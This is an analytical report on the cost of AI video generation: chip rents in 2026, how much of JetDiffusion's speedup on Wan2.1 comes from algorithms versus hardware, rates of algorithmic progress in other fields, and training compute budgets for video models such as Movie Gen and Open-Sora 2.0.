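If a data centre already uses its full power supply, replacing all its H100s with B200s would let it generate only about 4% more video, because each clip takes 4% less energy.

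Smaller number formats should save more energy because each operation needs less circuit activity, but converting numbers between formats also takes energy. When Chung and colleagues ran language models on only 8 to 16 requests at a time, the 8-bit versions used more energy than the 16-bit ones in all seven comparisons. Video generation should avoid most of this problem, because an ordinary clip gives the chip far more work at once.

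### Rents in 2026

If new chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year, an old chip's rent should fall by about a third each year to stay competitive. Rents were not following that pattern in late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports H100 transactions at $2.74 an hour and a median advertised rate of $3.53 in mid-October. On 28 November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85. H100 rents also rose that week, four years after the chip came out.

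At $9.52, a B200 costs 3.5 times as much to rent as an H100 at its transaction price. Its advantage on Llama is also 3.5-fold, so a company running a chatbot would pay the same for the same work on either chip. An unchanged 16-bit video model speeds up only 1.7-fold, so a company running one would pay about twice as much per clip as on the H100, or about 60% more if the H100 is priced at its advertised rate. The two chips' rents come from different weeks and possibly different methods, but the gap is too wide for these differences to explain all of it.

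Owners of the chips do better than renters. SemiAnalysis' costs per token imply that a B200 costs owners about 1.5 times as much per hour as an H100, which would make video about 12% cheaper on the newer chip. Renters can save money by using smaller number formats. The B200's peak speed at 4 bits is 4.5 times the H100's at 8 bits, which would more than make up for paying 3.5 times the rent if the model keeps its quality and the software gets close to those speeds.

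The most likely reason renters weren't getting the gain is that chips were scarce. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run language models was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed was growing about tenfold. Video companies rent from the same pool of chips, so demand for chatbots and coding agents can raise the cost of a clip.

### More chips do not make a clip cheaper

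Total AI computing power has grown much faster than performance per dollar. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a total of 15 million H100 equivalents in January, along with an estimate that the chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

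Much of this growth comes from spending. In Epoch's price data, the computing capacity sold per quarter rose about 2.8-fold between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Buyers spent 1.56 times as much, and the rest of the increase came from a 1.8-fold rise in performance per dollar, the only part that made computing cheaper.

Fifteen million H100s running Wan2.1-14B with the setup Delavande and colleagues used could generate about 690 million five-second clips a day. Adding chips would raise that number, but it can lower the price of a clip only indirectly, by easing a shortage and reducing the cost of renting chips.

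Some measures of capacity also depend on the type of work. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agents are language models with long inputs, so they benefit from faster memory. Video generation depends mainly on arithmetic, so 2.6-fold is the better estimate of how much more video the world could generate with unchanged models.

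## Dividing the gain between algorithms and hardware

With its original method, Wan2.1-14B would take an estimated 3,177 seconds to make a five-second clip on an RTX 5090. JetDiffusion makes one on a GB300 in 4.11 seconds, which is 773 times as fast. Both the method and the chip changed between those two figures. Wu and colleagues give a time for each method on each chip, so the credit can be divided:

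| | RTX 5090 | GB300 | Gain from the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Wan2.1-14B | 3,177 s (estimated) | 489 s | 6.5-fold |
| JetDiffusion | 11.64 s | 4.11 s | 2.8-fold |
| Gain from the method | 273-fold | 119-fold | |

### Why the shares need logarithms

Speedups multiply, so counting the seconds that each change saves gives misleading shares. Suppose a clip takes 1,000 seconds, and a better method and a better chip each make it ten times as fast. If the method comes first, it saves 900 seconds and the chip saves only 90. If the chip comes first, the figures swap, although the two improvements are equally large. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so they give each improvement half the credit in either order:

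**algorithms' share = log(gain from the method) ÷ log(total gain)**

For the Wan clip, the algorithms' share still depends on whether the method or the chip is changed first. Changing the method first, on the RTX 5090, gives a 273-fold gain, and changing the chip then multiplies that by 2.8. Measured in natural logarithms, the algorithms' share of the total gain is 5.61 ÷ 6.65, or 84%. Changing the chip first gives a 6.5-fold gain, and changing the method then multiplies that by 119, so the algorithms' share is 4.78 ÷ 6.65, or 72%.

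Neither order is more correct, so the usual solution is to average them. That gives algorithms 78% of the credit, equivalent to a 180-fold gain from the method and a 4.3-fold gain from the chip. The average over all possible orders is called the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used it to divide progress in image recognition among algorithms, compute and data, three factors that can change in six orders.

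The gap between 72% and 84% comes almost entirely from low-precision arithmetic. On the RTX 5090, a pass with sparse attention takes 15.4 seconds in 16-bit numbers, while a JetDiffusion pass takes 3.57. On the GB300, a 16-bit pass with sparse attention would take about 2.26 seconds, estimated by subtracting the time that 16-bit sparse attention saves from the time of an ordinary pass, while a JetDiffusion pass takes 1.28. Low precision makes a pass about 4.3 times as fast on the RTX 5090 but only 1.8 times as fast on the GB300. If JetDiffusion made its three passes in 16-bit numbers, it would be about 67 times as fast as the original on the RTX 5090 and 69 times as fast on the GB300, so the order would hardly matter.

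The chip's share in this example reflects the difference between a small chip and a large one, not hardware progress. The RTX 5090 and the GB300 both belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but the RTX 5090 is a consumer card with 32 gigabytes of memory, and the GB300 is a much larger and more expensive data-centre chip.

The comparison also leaves out price. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB300 costs $2.31 to $5.00 an hour. At those rates, it generates the original clip more cheaply than an RTX 5090 only if the RTX 5090 costs more than 36 to 77 cents an hour. JetDiffusion makes the RTX 5090 more competitive by raising that break-even rate to between 82 cents and $1.77.

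Erdil and Besiroglu cite a cleaner version of this test from another field. Koch and colleagues (2022) ran old and new optimization programs on old and new computers, covering about 20 years of progress. The computers had become about 20 times as fast. The algorithms had improved about ninefold for linear problems and 50-fold for problems that also require whole-number answers. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed 42% of the total gain in the first case and 57% in the second.

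### Fewer passes and cheaper passes

The time Wan's main network takes is exactly the number of passes multiplied by the time per pass, so the share of the speedup credited to each factor doesn't depend on which one is counted first.

| | RTX 5090 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 100 → 3, or 33-fold | 100 → 3, or 33-fold |
| Time per pass | 32.6 → 3.57 s, or 9.1-fold | 4.88 → 1.28 s, or 3.8-fold |
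| Share from fewer passes | 61% | 72% |

So distillation is the largest single source of the gain on both chips. Wu and colleagues also built up the full speedup on the RTX 5090 one change at a time. They measured the last two running times and estimated the others.

| Change | Time after it | Gain | Share of the total gain, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop guidance (100 passes to 50) | 1,591 s | 2.0-fold | 12% |
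| Cut 50 passes to 3 | 100 s | 15.9-fold | 49% |
| Sparse, low-precision attention | 34.7 s | 2.9-fold | 19% |
| 4-bit multiplication by the weights | 15.6 s | 2.2-fold | 14% |
| Smaller decoder | 11.6 s | 1.3-fold | 5% |

The speedups in the later rows depend heavily on the order of the changes. The smaller decoder saves about four seconds wherever it comes. That makes generation 1.3 times as fast when the decoder is the last change, but would have shortened the original 3,177 seconds by only about 0.1% if it had been the first.

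The 4-bit multiplication shows the same effect within a single pass, where the times of the operations add up. It saves about 6.5 seconds per pass whether attention is fast or ordinary. With fast attention, the pass drops from 9.9 to 3.5 seconds, a 2.9-fold gain. With ordinary attention, it would drop from 31.7 to 25.3 seconds, only a 1.26-fold gain. A table that adds improvements one by one can therefore overstate the importance of the last ones.

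### The gain since early 2025

A fairer test of hardware progress compares the method's gain on a fixed chip with the improvement in chip price-performance over the same period. Alibaba released Wan2.1 in February 2025, and JetDiffusion appeared in November 2026, 21 months later. At the 49% a year that Epoch AI estimates, price-performance improves by a factor of:

1.49^(21/12) = 2.0

The method's gain on a GB300 was 119-fold, so algorithms account for 87% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. The method improved about 15-fold per year and the chips 1.5-fold.

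The twofold figure for chips is uncertain, but probably not by enough to change the result. Epoch's confidence interval is 1.7 to 2.4, and its data end in 2025, so the figure assumes the trend continued. As explained in the previous section, moving from the H100 to the GB200 made a 16-bit video model only 10 to 15% cheaper. With a hardware gain that small, the algorithms' share would be above 95%.

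The 119-fold figure is the main source of doubt. The clips compared were of similar quality, since viewers in Wu and colleagues' blind study preferred the accelerated model about as often as the original. But the baseline for JetDiffusion was a slow way of running Wan, and some of the methods that made JetDiffusion fast already existed when Wan came out.

### How the baseline inflates a speedup

Two groups report very different speedups for TurboDiffusion, the earlier accelerated version of Wan2.1-14B. Its developers, Zhang and colleagues, report a 199-fold speedup on an RTX 5090, from 4,767 seconds to 24. Wu and colleagues measured a 99.8-fold speedup with their own reproduction of TurboDiffusion, from 3,260 seconds to 32.7.

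The disagreement is almost entirely about the setup:

- **Baseline.** Zhang and colleagues' original is 1.46 times as slow.
- **Number of passes.** Zhang and colleagues ran the accelerated model with three passes, while Wu and colleagues used four. This makes a difference of 1.33.
- **Time per pass.** Zhang and colleagues' figure works out at 8.0 seconds per pass and Wu and colleagues' at 8.2, a difference of only 1.02.

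The product of these factors explains the whole twofold gap. The two groups report nearly the same speed for TurboDiffusion but different speeds for Wan.

The baselines probably differ so much because the 14-billion-parameter model does not fit in the card's memory. A program then has to move parameters in and out during generation, and programs can differ in how efficiently they do this. The smaller Wan2.1-1.3B does fit. Zhang and colleagues timed it at 184 seconds, and Wu and colleagues timed it at 101 seconds on a smaller clip. Correcting for clip size with the FLOP formula reduces the gap to only about 17%.

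Zhang and colleagues' times also exclude text encoding and video decoding. In Wu and colleagues' tests, everything outside the main network added about seven seconds when TurboDiffusion used Wan's own decoder. Adding seven seconds to both of Zhang and colleagues' times would lower the factor from 199 to about 150.

Even a carefully measured baseline can be slower than the setup an informed user would choose. Delavande and colleagues note that the public Hugging Face version of Wan2.1 leaves out two optimizations described in the Wan Team's report. Caching made the model up to 1.62 times as fast, and 8-bit numbers made it about 1.27 times as fast. If these gains multiply, Wan could have run about twice as fast from the start, and JetDiffusion's gain on the GB300 would fall to about 58-fold.

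On the RTX 5090, Wu and colleagues' original model calculates attention with FlashAttention-2, a widely used 16-bit program. Switching to SageAttention2++, a lower-precision alternative from May 2025 that needs no retraining, cuts the time for a pass from 32.6 to 17.7 seconds. The speedup of JetDiffusion's main network falls from 307-fold to 167-fold when measured against this faster version.

The GB300 baseline is biased in the opposite direction. It uses FlashAttention-4, which came out a year after Wan, so the original model runs faster in this test than it would have with the attention software of early 2025. The 119-fold figure leaves out that improvement.

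### How much of the method was already known

CausVid had already used distillation to generate video in four denoising steps two months before Wan2.1 came out, so the largest part of the 119-fold gain comes from a technique that predates Wan2.1. Applying distillation to a larger model at 720p was still an advance, but a different kind from inventing the technique.

To see how much this matters, suppose that someone had been able to run a four-pass student of Wan2.1-14B on the day of its release, at the same quality. On a GB300, it would have taken about 21 seconds:

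4 × 4.88 + 1.4 = 20.9 seconds

JetDiffusion takes 4.11 seconds, so the gain over 21 months would be 5.1-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. This understates what users gained, because nobody had such a student for a model this large in February 2025. But it is probably a more accurate measure of the gain from new ideas since Wan's release than 119-fold.

The gain from low-precision arithmetic could also be credited entirely to hardware or entirely to algorithms, because it required both new chips and new training. Combining Epoch's trend of 49% a year with the gain from a 4-bit model counts part of the improvement twice. The 16-bit version of the trend, about 40% a year, avoids this and gives a 1.8-fold gain over 21 months.

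The table shows how these choices change the algorithms' share. All rows are for the GB300 over the 21 months from Wan2.1 to JetDiffusion. Where low precision counts as a hardware gain, the hardware total combines a 1.8-fold improvement in 16-bit price-performance with a gain of about 1.7-fold from low precision.

| How to count | Gain from algorithms | Gain from chips | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
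| As measured | 119-fold | 2.0-fold | 87% |
| Original already uses caching and 8-bit numbers | 58-fold | 2.0-fold | 85% |
| Chips get the credit for low precision | 69-fold | 3.1-fold | 79% |
| Four-pass student already available | 5.1-fold | 2.0-fold | 70% |
| Four-pass student already available, and chips get the credit for low precision | 3.0-fold | 3.1-fold | 49% |

Algorithms contributed much more than hardware in every row except the last, where the two contributed about equally. Overall, algorithms seem to have contributed between half and nine tenths of the gain, and probably more than two thirds.

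### A slower pace after the first jump

The yearly rate of 15-fold is a poor guide to the future because most of the gain came from a single step, the cut from 100 passes to a few. The systems that came after that step have improved more slowly. Wu and colleagues compared three of them on an RTX 5090, each making the same size of clip in three passes:

| System | Date | Time in the main network | VBench total |
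|---|---|---|---|
| TurboDiffusion | December 2025 | 26.5 s | 80.16 |
| LightWan2.2 | July 2026 | 11.6 s | 83.63 |
| JetDiffusion | November 2026 | 10.7 s | 83.78 |

Generation time fell 2.5-fold in the 11 months from TurboDiffusion to JetDiffusion, or about 2.7-fold per year. JetDiffusion's clips were also better, so the gain at a fixed quality was somewhat larger. But LightWan2.2, an accelerated version of the newer Wan2.2 model, had already achieved nearly all of the improvement by July. JetDiffusion is only 1.09 times as fast as LightWan2.2, and viewers in the blind study liked the two about equally.

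This comparison slightly understates JetDiffusion's speed advantage, because LightWan2.2's released version takes four passes. When each system runs its usual number of passes, JetDiffusion is 1.59 times as fast.

### From the laboratory to the customer

List prices at a fixed quality fell roughly two- to eightfold a year, far less than 15-fold. That decline also reflects better chips and competition between sellers.

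Several things can keep a laboratory speedup from reaching buyers. A commercial service that already used a distilled model in early 2025 had little to gain from the largest step. A company whose data centres use H100s cannot use 4-bit arithmetic. Sellers can also keep the saving as profit, or spend it on larger models, longer clips and sound.

The speedups also depend on the model and clip tested. Wu and colleagues tested only Wan2.1, with clips of 61 and 77 frames, and leave other designs and longer clips to later work. On the RTX 5090, JetDiffusion's gain was 119-fold for the 1.3-billion-parameter model at 480p, less than half of its gain for the larger model at 720p. (The larger model's gain on the GB300 was also 119-fold, by coincidence.) Sparse attention can skip more computation when sequences are longer, so a developer can report a larger speedup just by testing a longer or higher-resolution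 clip.

### Rates for language models

Researchers have studied algorithmic progress more thoroughly in language models, where many more models have published prices and test scores. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and worked out what it cost to run each model on a benchmark. They then fitted this equation:

**log(cost of the benchmark) = a + b × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × time**

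The second term adjusts for quality, so c measures how fast the cost falls at a given score. For models that offered the best score at their price, the cost fell about five- to tenfold a year.

To isolate the effect of algorithms on price, Gundlach and colleagues limited the data to open models and divided out the improvement in hardware. Any hosting company can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it, and a falling price is less likely to reflect a shrinking profit margin. After both adjustments, prices still fell about threefold a year.

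The same method, using logarithms, divides the fall in price among algorithms, hardware and competition. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, algorithms account for 70% of the fall on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, hardware for 21% and competition for 9%. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the shares are 48%, 15% and 37%. The rate for algorithms is almost the same on both tests (3.2- and 3.3-fold a year), but competition cut prices much more on the mathematics problems.

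Gundlach and colleagues make a small error in their hardware correction. They reduce the cost by 30% a year, but the trend they cite is a 30% annual rise in performance per dollar, which lowers costs by only 23%. Correcting this raises the rate on GPQA Diamond from 3.2-fold to 3.5-fold a year. Using Epoch's newer figure of 49% instead of 30% for the rise in performance per dollar lowers the rate to 3.1-fold, so the estimate remains roughly threefold.

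The choice of models matters much more. The 90% confidence interval on GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5- to 6.8-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, rather than only those with the best score for their price, the algorithmic gain disappeared (0.85-fold a year, interval 0.4 to 1.7). Developers may have designed many of the added models for something other than a cheap GPQA score, such as speed or coding ability.

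An earlier version of the work, *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, removed the effect of hardware differently. It compared old and new models at the prices that hosting companies charged in mid-2025, when all the models ran on current chips, so differences in price could not come from older hardware. Open models became roughly three to 12 times cheaper a year at a fixed score, depending on the method.

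Estimates for training are even less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. It used three families of Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with training compute, then attributed the rest of the improvement to algorithms. The estimated compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year, but results from the three families ranged from no improvement to 50-fold.

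These ranges are wide partly because an algorithm's advantage can depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of language network. The transformer needed 7.9 times less training compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. JetDiffusion likewise produced a larger gain on the larger Wan model.

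### Image recognition, and the three fields compared

In an older example from image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 study used more than a hundred models that classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test. They fitted each model's accuracy to its training compute, training set size and publication year. They estimated that algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of four to 25 months.

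Algorithms explained between 25% and 71% of the improvement from one well-known model to another, averaged over the six possible orders. Their share was largest in the early years, when developers had not yet increased compute as much. In this study, "compute" means the number of operations in training, which grows when a developer buys more chips, even if the chips are no better. These percentages are therefore not comparable with the Wan shares above.

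The result also depends on the performance target. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if researchers simply track the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy, the halving time is 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and less than one month for 88%. Older models could hardly reach the higher target with any amount of compute, so newer ones look far more efficient. The price series for video had a similar weakness, because the yearly fall changed several-fold depending on the minimum rating.

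| What became cheaper | Yearly gain from algorithms | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Running language models, fixed GPQA Diamond score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Training language models, fixed capability (Ho and colleagues) | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Training image-recognition models, fixed accuracy (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Running Wan2.1-14B, from 100 passes in February 2025 | 15-fold | one comparison |
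| Running Wan2.1-14B, from an assumed four passes in February 2025 | 2.5-fold | one comparison |
| Running accelerated 14-billion-parameter Wan models, December 2025 to November 2026 | 2.7-fold | one comparison |

The Wan figures in the last two rows are close to the central estimates for the other fields. The match could be partly chance, since each row is based on a single pair of systems. Still, it suggests that the 15-fold rate reflects an unusual one-time saving and that video models otherwise improve at about the same pace as other AI models.

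### No direct measurement for video

No published study appears to have measured, across many models, how fast the compute needed to generate video of a fixed quality has fallen. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares four estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, three for language models and one for image recognition, for use in a model of how AI might speed up its own development. The estimates range from 1.09-fold to 3.2-fold a year, and Tadepalli's combined estimate is 2.5-fold. The lowest counts only improvements that help models of every size equally.

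The quality and compute of open video models have been measured separately. Artificial Analysis has blind ratings of the models but does not measure their compute. Delavande and colleagues timed open models on one chip but did not rate the clips. A direct study would run open models from different dates on the same chip, using the best software available at each date, and have viewers rate the clips on one scale. The trend would be the change over time in the fewest chip-seconds needed to reach a given rating.

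Such a study could find faster progress than the Wan comparison does. JetDiffusion keeps Wan2.1's 14 billion parameters and reduces the compute needed to run them. For language models, much of the reduction in compute comes from newer models that reach the same score with fewer active parameters (those used for each token). If a newer video model with 5 billion parameters matched the quality of Wan2.1-14B, each pass would need far less arithmetic even without distillation or sparse attention, and the speedups for Wan alone would not include that gain.

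## The cost of training a video model

A smaller model can sometimes match a larger one, but usually only after more training. Because a developer pays for training once and for generation with every clip, a more expensive training run can reduce the total cost. The training budgets below range from about 1,200 chip-hours to more than 20 million.

### From chips and days to a budget

There are two ways to estimate training compute. One uses the chips and the other uses the model:

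**training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization**

**training FLOP = 3 × FLOP per pass × clips seen**

The factor of 3 comes from running one ordinary pass and one backward pass for each training clip. The backward pass calculates how to adjust every weight and uses about twice the compute of the ordinary pass. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (Besnier, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule.

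*Open-Sora 2.0* (2025), from the company HPC-AI Tech, gives enough detail to apply the first formula. Training used Nvidia's H200 chip, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed but has more memory.

| Stage | Chips | Days | Chip-days | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-pixel video from text | 224 | 10 | 2,240 | $107,500 |
| 256-pixel video from text or an image | 192 | 2 | 384 | $18,400 |
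| 768-pixel video from text or an image | 192 | 8 | 1,536 | $73,700 |
| Total | | 20 | 4,160 | $199,600 |

Utilization peaked at 38% in the first two stages and reached 36% in the last. At those rates, the whole run took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The second formula works better for Meta's 30-billion-parameter Movie Gen. *Movie Gen* (2024) lists the number of clips in each stage, and the model has 48 layers and a width of 6,144. A full-length 768-pixel clip has 73,728 latent tokens, so a forward pass takes 1.08 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and training on the clip takes three times that. Training on 73.8 million such clips would take 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Earlier stages on images and 256-pixel video bring the total to 3.2 × 10²⁴. Some clips were shorter, and if the average was three quarters of full length, the total falls to 2.1 × 10²⁴. At an assumed 40% utilization, these two totals correspond to 1.5 to 2.2 million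 H100-hours.

The same method gives a rough estimate of the compute needed to train a model like Wan2.1-14B. Assuming it was trained on as many 720p clips as Movie Gen was trained on at 768 pixels, the 720p stage alone would take 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1.1 million H100-hours.

### The estimate for the first Sora

Sora's training compute is much harder to estimate, because OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* omits all details of the model and its implementation. Factorial Funds again started from the roughly 10²¹ FLOP used to train the image model DiT-XL. The firm reused its factor of 30 for model size, halved its factor of 180 for video on the assumption that still images made up half the training data, and multiplied by 4 to 10 for a larger dataset. This gives an estimate of 1.1 to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

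Factorial Funds converts this to between 4,211 and 10,528 H100s running for a month, but those numbers assume 100% utilization. At 40%, OpenAI would have needed 10,500 to 26,300 chips. The FLOP estimate omits attention between frames, as the estimate for generation does, which biases it low. It also treats every training video as a minute long, which probably biases it high, since Movie Gen's training clips lasted four to 16 seconds.

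### Disclosed and estimated budgets

ByteDance trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch in 665,000 H100-hours, according to *Seaweed-7B* (2025). The survey *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026) puts this at about 3% of the compute for Nvidia's Cosmos, which implies about 22 million H100-hours for Cosmos. *Pyramidal Flow Matching for Efficient Video Generative Modeling* (2024) reports a much smaller training run of 20,700 hours on the older A100.

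| Model | Date | Chip-hours | Training FLOP | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | Feb 2024 | 7.6–19 million (H100) | 1.1–2.7 × 10²⁵ | Estimated by Factorial Funds, with utilization corrected to 40% |
| Pyramidal flow model | Oct 2024 | 20,700 (A100) | 9 × 10²¹ | Hours disclosed, FLOP estimated |
| Movie Gen | Oct 2024 | 1.5–2.2 million (H100) | 2–3 × 10²⁴ | Estimated from disclosed clips and dimensions |
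| Cosmos | by 2025 | about 22 million (H100) | 3 × 10²⁵ | Estimated from the survey's ratio |
| Step-Video-T2V | Feb 2025 | 0.5–1 million | 0.7–1.4 × 10²⁴ | Estimated from the cost ratio in *Open-Sora 2.0* |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | Mar 2025 | 99,840 (H200) | 1.3 × 10²³ | Hours and utilization disclosed |
| Seaweed-7B | Apr 2025 | 665,000 (H100) | 9 × 10²³ | Hours disclosed, FLOP estimated |
| Driving model, 9 billion parameters | Aug 2026 | about 1,200 (H100) | 1.7 × 10²¹ | FLOP per clip disclosed by Besnier and colleagues, hours estimated |

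All conversions between hours and FLOP assume 40% utilization, except for Open-Sora 2.0. Cosmos is a family of models, so its total may cover more than one model. The driving model has by far the smallest budget, partly because it makes only 2.5-second clips at 320 × 416. None of these budgets is for a leading commercial model of 2026, so the table is a poor guide to the current cost of training one.

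### Did $200,000 buy a top model?

*Open-Sora 2.0* reports that its model is comparable to HunyuanVideo and Runway's Gen-3 Alpha, and that it cost five to ten times less to train than Movie Gen and Step-Video-T2V.

The quality claim has fair support for early 2025. Ten professional evaluators compared clips from 100 prompts without knowing which model made them, and each model got only one attempt per prompt. Open-Sora 2.0 beat leading models including Gen-3 Alpha, Luma's Ray2, HunyuanVideo and Step-Video-T2V on at least two of three criteria (visual quality, following the prompt and motion). On VBench, it scored higher than HunyuanVideo and came within 0.69 points of OpenAI's Sora. But with 100 prompts, the margin of error on a win rate is about ten percentage points, and Wan2.1, released a month earlier, isn't among the named rivals.

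Much of that quality came from work that the $200,000 did not pay for. The developers started from Flux, an open image model with 11 billion parameters, so their model could already produce images and mainly had to learn motion. When generating video from text, Open-Sora 2.0 by default uses Flux to create the first frame and then animates it. The developers credit this approach for the high VBench score. They also started from HunyuanVideo's autoencoder and used existing language models to caption the training clips.

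The $200,000 covers one complete run at $2 per chip-hour and excludes experiments, data preparation and salaries. At the 2026 market rates that Coignion and colleagues give for H100-class chips, the same chip-hours would cost between $216,000 and $791,000.

Open-Sora 2.0 was nevertheless cheap to train. Movie Gen's estimated chip time would cost $3.0 to $4.4 million at the same $2 an hour, or 15 to 22 times as much, so the claim of five to ten times looks too low for that model. Seaweed-7B, whose chip time would cost about $1.3 million, is a better guide to the cost of training from scratch.

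Training mostly at low resolution also saved money. A training step on 129 frames takes 40 times as long at 768 pixels as at 256 pixels, so the developers taught the model motion at 256 pixels and used 63% of their chip time at that resolution. Movie Gen's developers instead used about three quarters of its training compute at 768 pixels.

### Pyramidal flow matching

Jin and colleagues apply the same idea within a single clip. At the start of denoising, a clip is almost pure noise and has no fine detail, so processing it at full resolution wastes compute. Their method divides denoising into three stages:

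1. The model removes the heaviest noise at a quarter of the final width and height.
2. The program enlarges the result to half size, adds a little noise, and the model continues.
3. The program enlarges it again, and the model finishes at full size.

The added noise is necessary because enlarging the picture copies each point, along with its noise, into a block of four, while the model was trained on noise that is independent at every point. One network handles all three stages, and it is trained in each to turn a noisy, enlarged picture into a cleaner and sharper one.

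Halving a picture's width and height leaves a quarter of the tokens, and halving them again leaves a sixteenth. If training is split equally among quarter-size, half-size and full-size pictures, the average number of tokens falls to 44% of the number for full-size training, and the compute for attention falls to 36%.

In a second pyramid, across time, the model generates one time slice after another and takes earlier slices as input at reduced resolution, with the oldest reduced the most. This shortens the training sequence for a ten-second clip from 119,040 tokens to at most 15,360.

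Training the pyramidal model took 20,700 A100-hours. Jin and colleagues put the figure for Open-Sora 1.2 at more than twice that, with 37,800 H100-hours and 4,800 hours on Huawei's Ascend chips. This understates the difference, since an H100 runs video models about twice as fast as an A100. Counting only the H100-hours, Open-Sora 1.2 used about 3.7 times as much compute as the pyramidal model. The pyramidal model also scored higher on VBench (81.72 against 79.76), although its Semantic score was lower.

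The two models differ in other ways, so a controlled test is better evidence for the method. With the same data, architecture and tokens per batch, image training converged almost three times as fast with the spatial pyramid as without it. The evidence for the time pyramid is weaker because it consists of sample clips, not a measured speedup. The savings apply mainly to training. A five-second clip at 384p still took 56 seconds to generate, which Jin and colleagues describe as comparable to ordinary models.

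### How large should the model be?

With a fixed budget, a developer can train a larger model on fewer clips or a smaller one on more. Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to many small training runs to predict the best choice for a large run. They usually predict validation loss, the model's error on clips it has not trained on.

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, fitted a law for the best model size. (This is a different Yin from the developer of DMD.) With N as the number of parameters and C as the training budget in FLOP, the law is:

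**best N = 1.5787 × C^0.4146**

A compute budget ten times as large therefore calls for a model only 2.6 times as large, and the rest of the increase goes to training on more data. *HunyuanVideo* (2024) reports a similar exponent of 0.36, which gives a factor of 2.3. Its developers chose 13 billion parameters partly to limit the cost of generating clips.

Yin and colleagues fitted their law to budgets between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They then tested it on a model with 0.72 billion parameters and a budget of 5.85 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the predicted loss was off by 0.15%. For Movie Gen's budget, the law gives an optimal size of about 19 to 23 billion parameters, compared with the model's actual 30 billion. But that budget is thousands of times larger than the largest they tested, and the researchers caution that their results from small, low-resolution models may not carry over to larger ones.

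Yin and colleagues also found that video models are unusually sensitive to the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the batch size (how much data goes into each update). Using the same settings for every model size made large models look better than they were. At 10²² FLOP, tuned settings led to a model 40% smaller with a similar loss. They describe 10²² FLOP as Movie Gen's budget, but Movie Gen's clip counts imply 200 to 300 times as much compute.

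Meta's test produced a different result. Its researchers trained models with 5, 9, 17 and 30 billion parameters on budgets of 1 to 1.7 × 10²² FLOP and found that the best sizes closely followed the law for Llama 3, Meta's language model. At 10²² FLOP, the best size under the law from Yin and colleagues is 2.1 billion parameters, less than half the size of the smallest model Meta tried. Meta's test covered only image training and a narrow range of budgets. The Llama 3 law is based on budgets of 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

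Besnier and colleagues ran the most ambitious test of scaling laws on video. They fitted a law to more than 200 training runs, with models of 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters, and used it to predict a loss of 0.0753 for a 9-billion-parameter model. The actual loss was 0.0781, an error of 3.6%. The 1.1-billion-parameter model had already reached 0.0828, so the larger model achieved only 63% of the predicted improvement, even with slightly more training than the prediction assumed. The researchers had to lower its learning rate partway through to keep training stable, which may explain part of the shortfall.

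### Did any video model pass 10²⁵ FLOP?

Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The mid-2025 version has 33 entries, including Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, which are all marked "speculative". Epoch could not rule out that Kling or Seedance also reached that threshold.

When a language model's training compute is unpublished, Epoch estimates it from benchmark scores. In tests, these estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. Video models have no shared benchmarks, so Epoch used Movie Gen as a reference point. It reasoned that Sora and Veo 2 probably took more compute than Movie Gen because people preferred their output and because OpenAI and Google have more chips.

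The argument is plausible but weak. Epoch puts Movie Gen slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP, while the calculation above gives only 2 to 3 × 10²⁴. If the lower figure is right, a better model could have used three times as much compute as Movie Gen and still have stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP. Better data or methods could also explain the difference in quality.

Epoch AI estimates that, for leading AI models of all kinds, chip speed rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training runs 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, chip speed accounts for about 27% of the growth in training compute, chip count for 41% and duration for 33%. Nearly three quarters of the growth therefore came from using more chips for longer, which makes a training run more expensive. If video models follow the same pattern, their training compute is growing mostly because developers are spending more.

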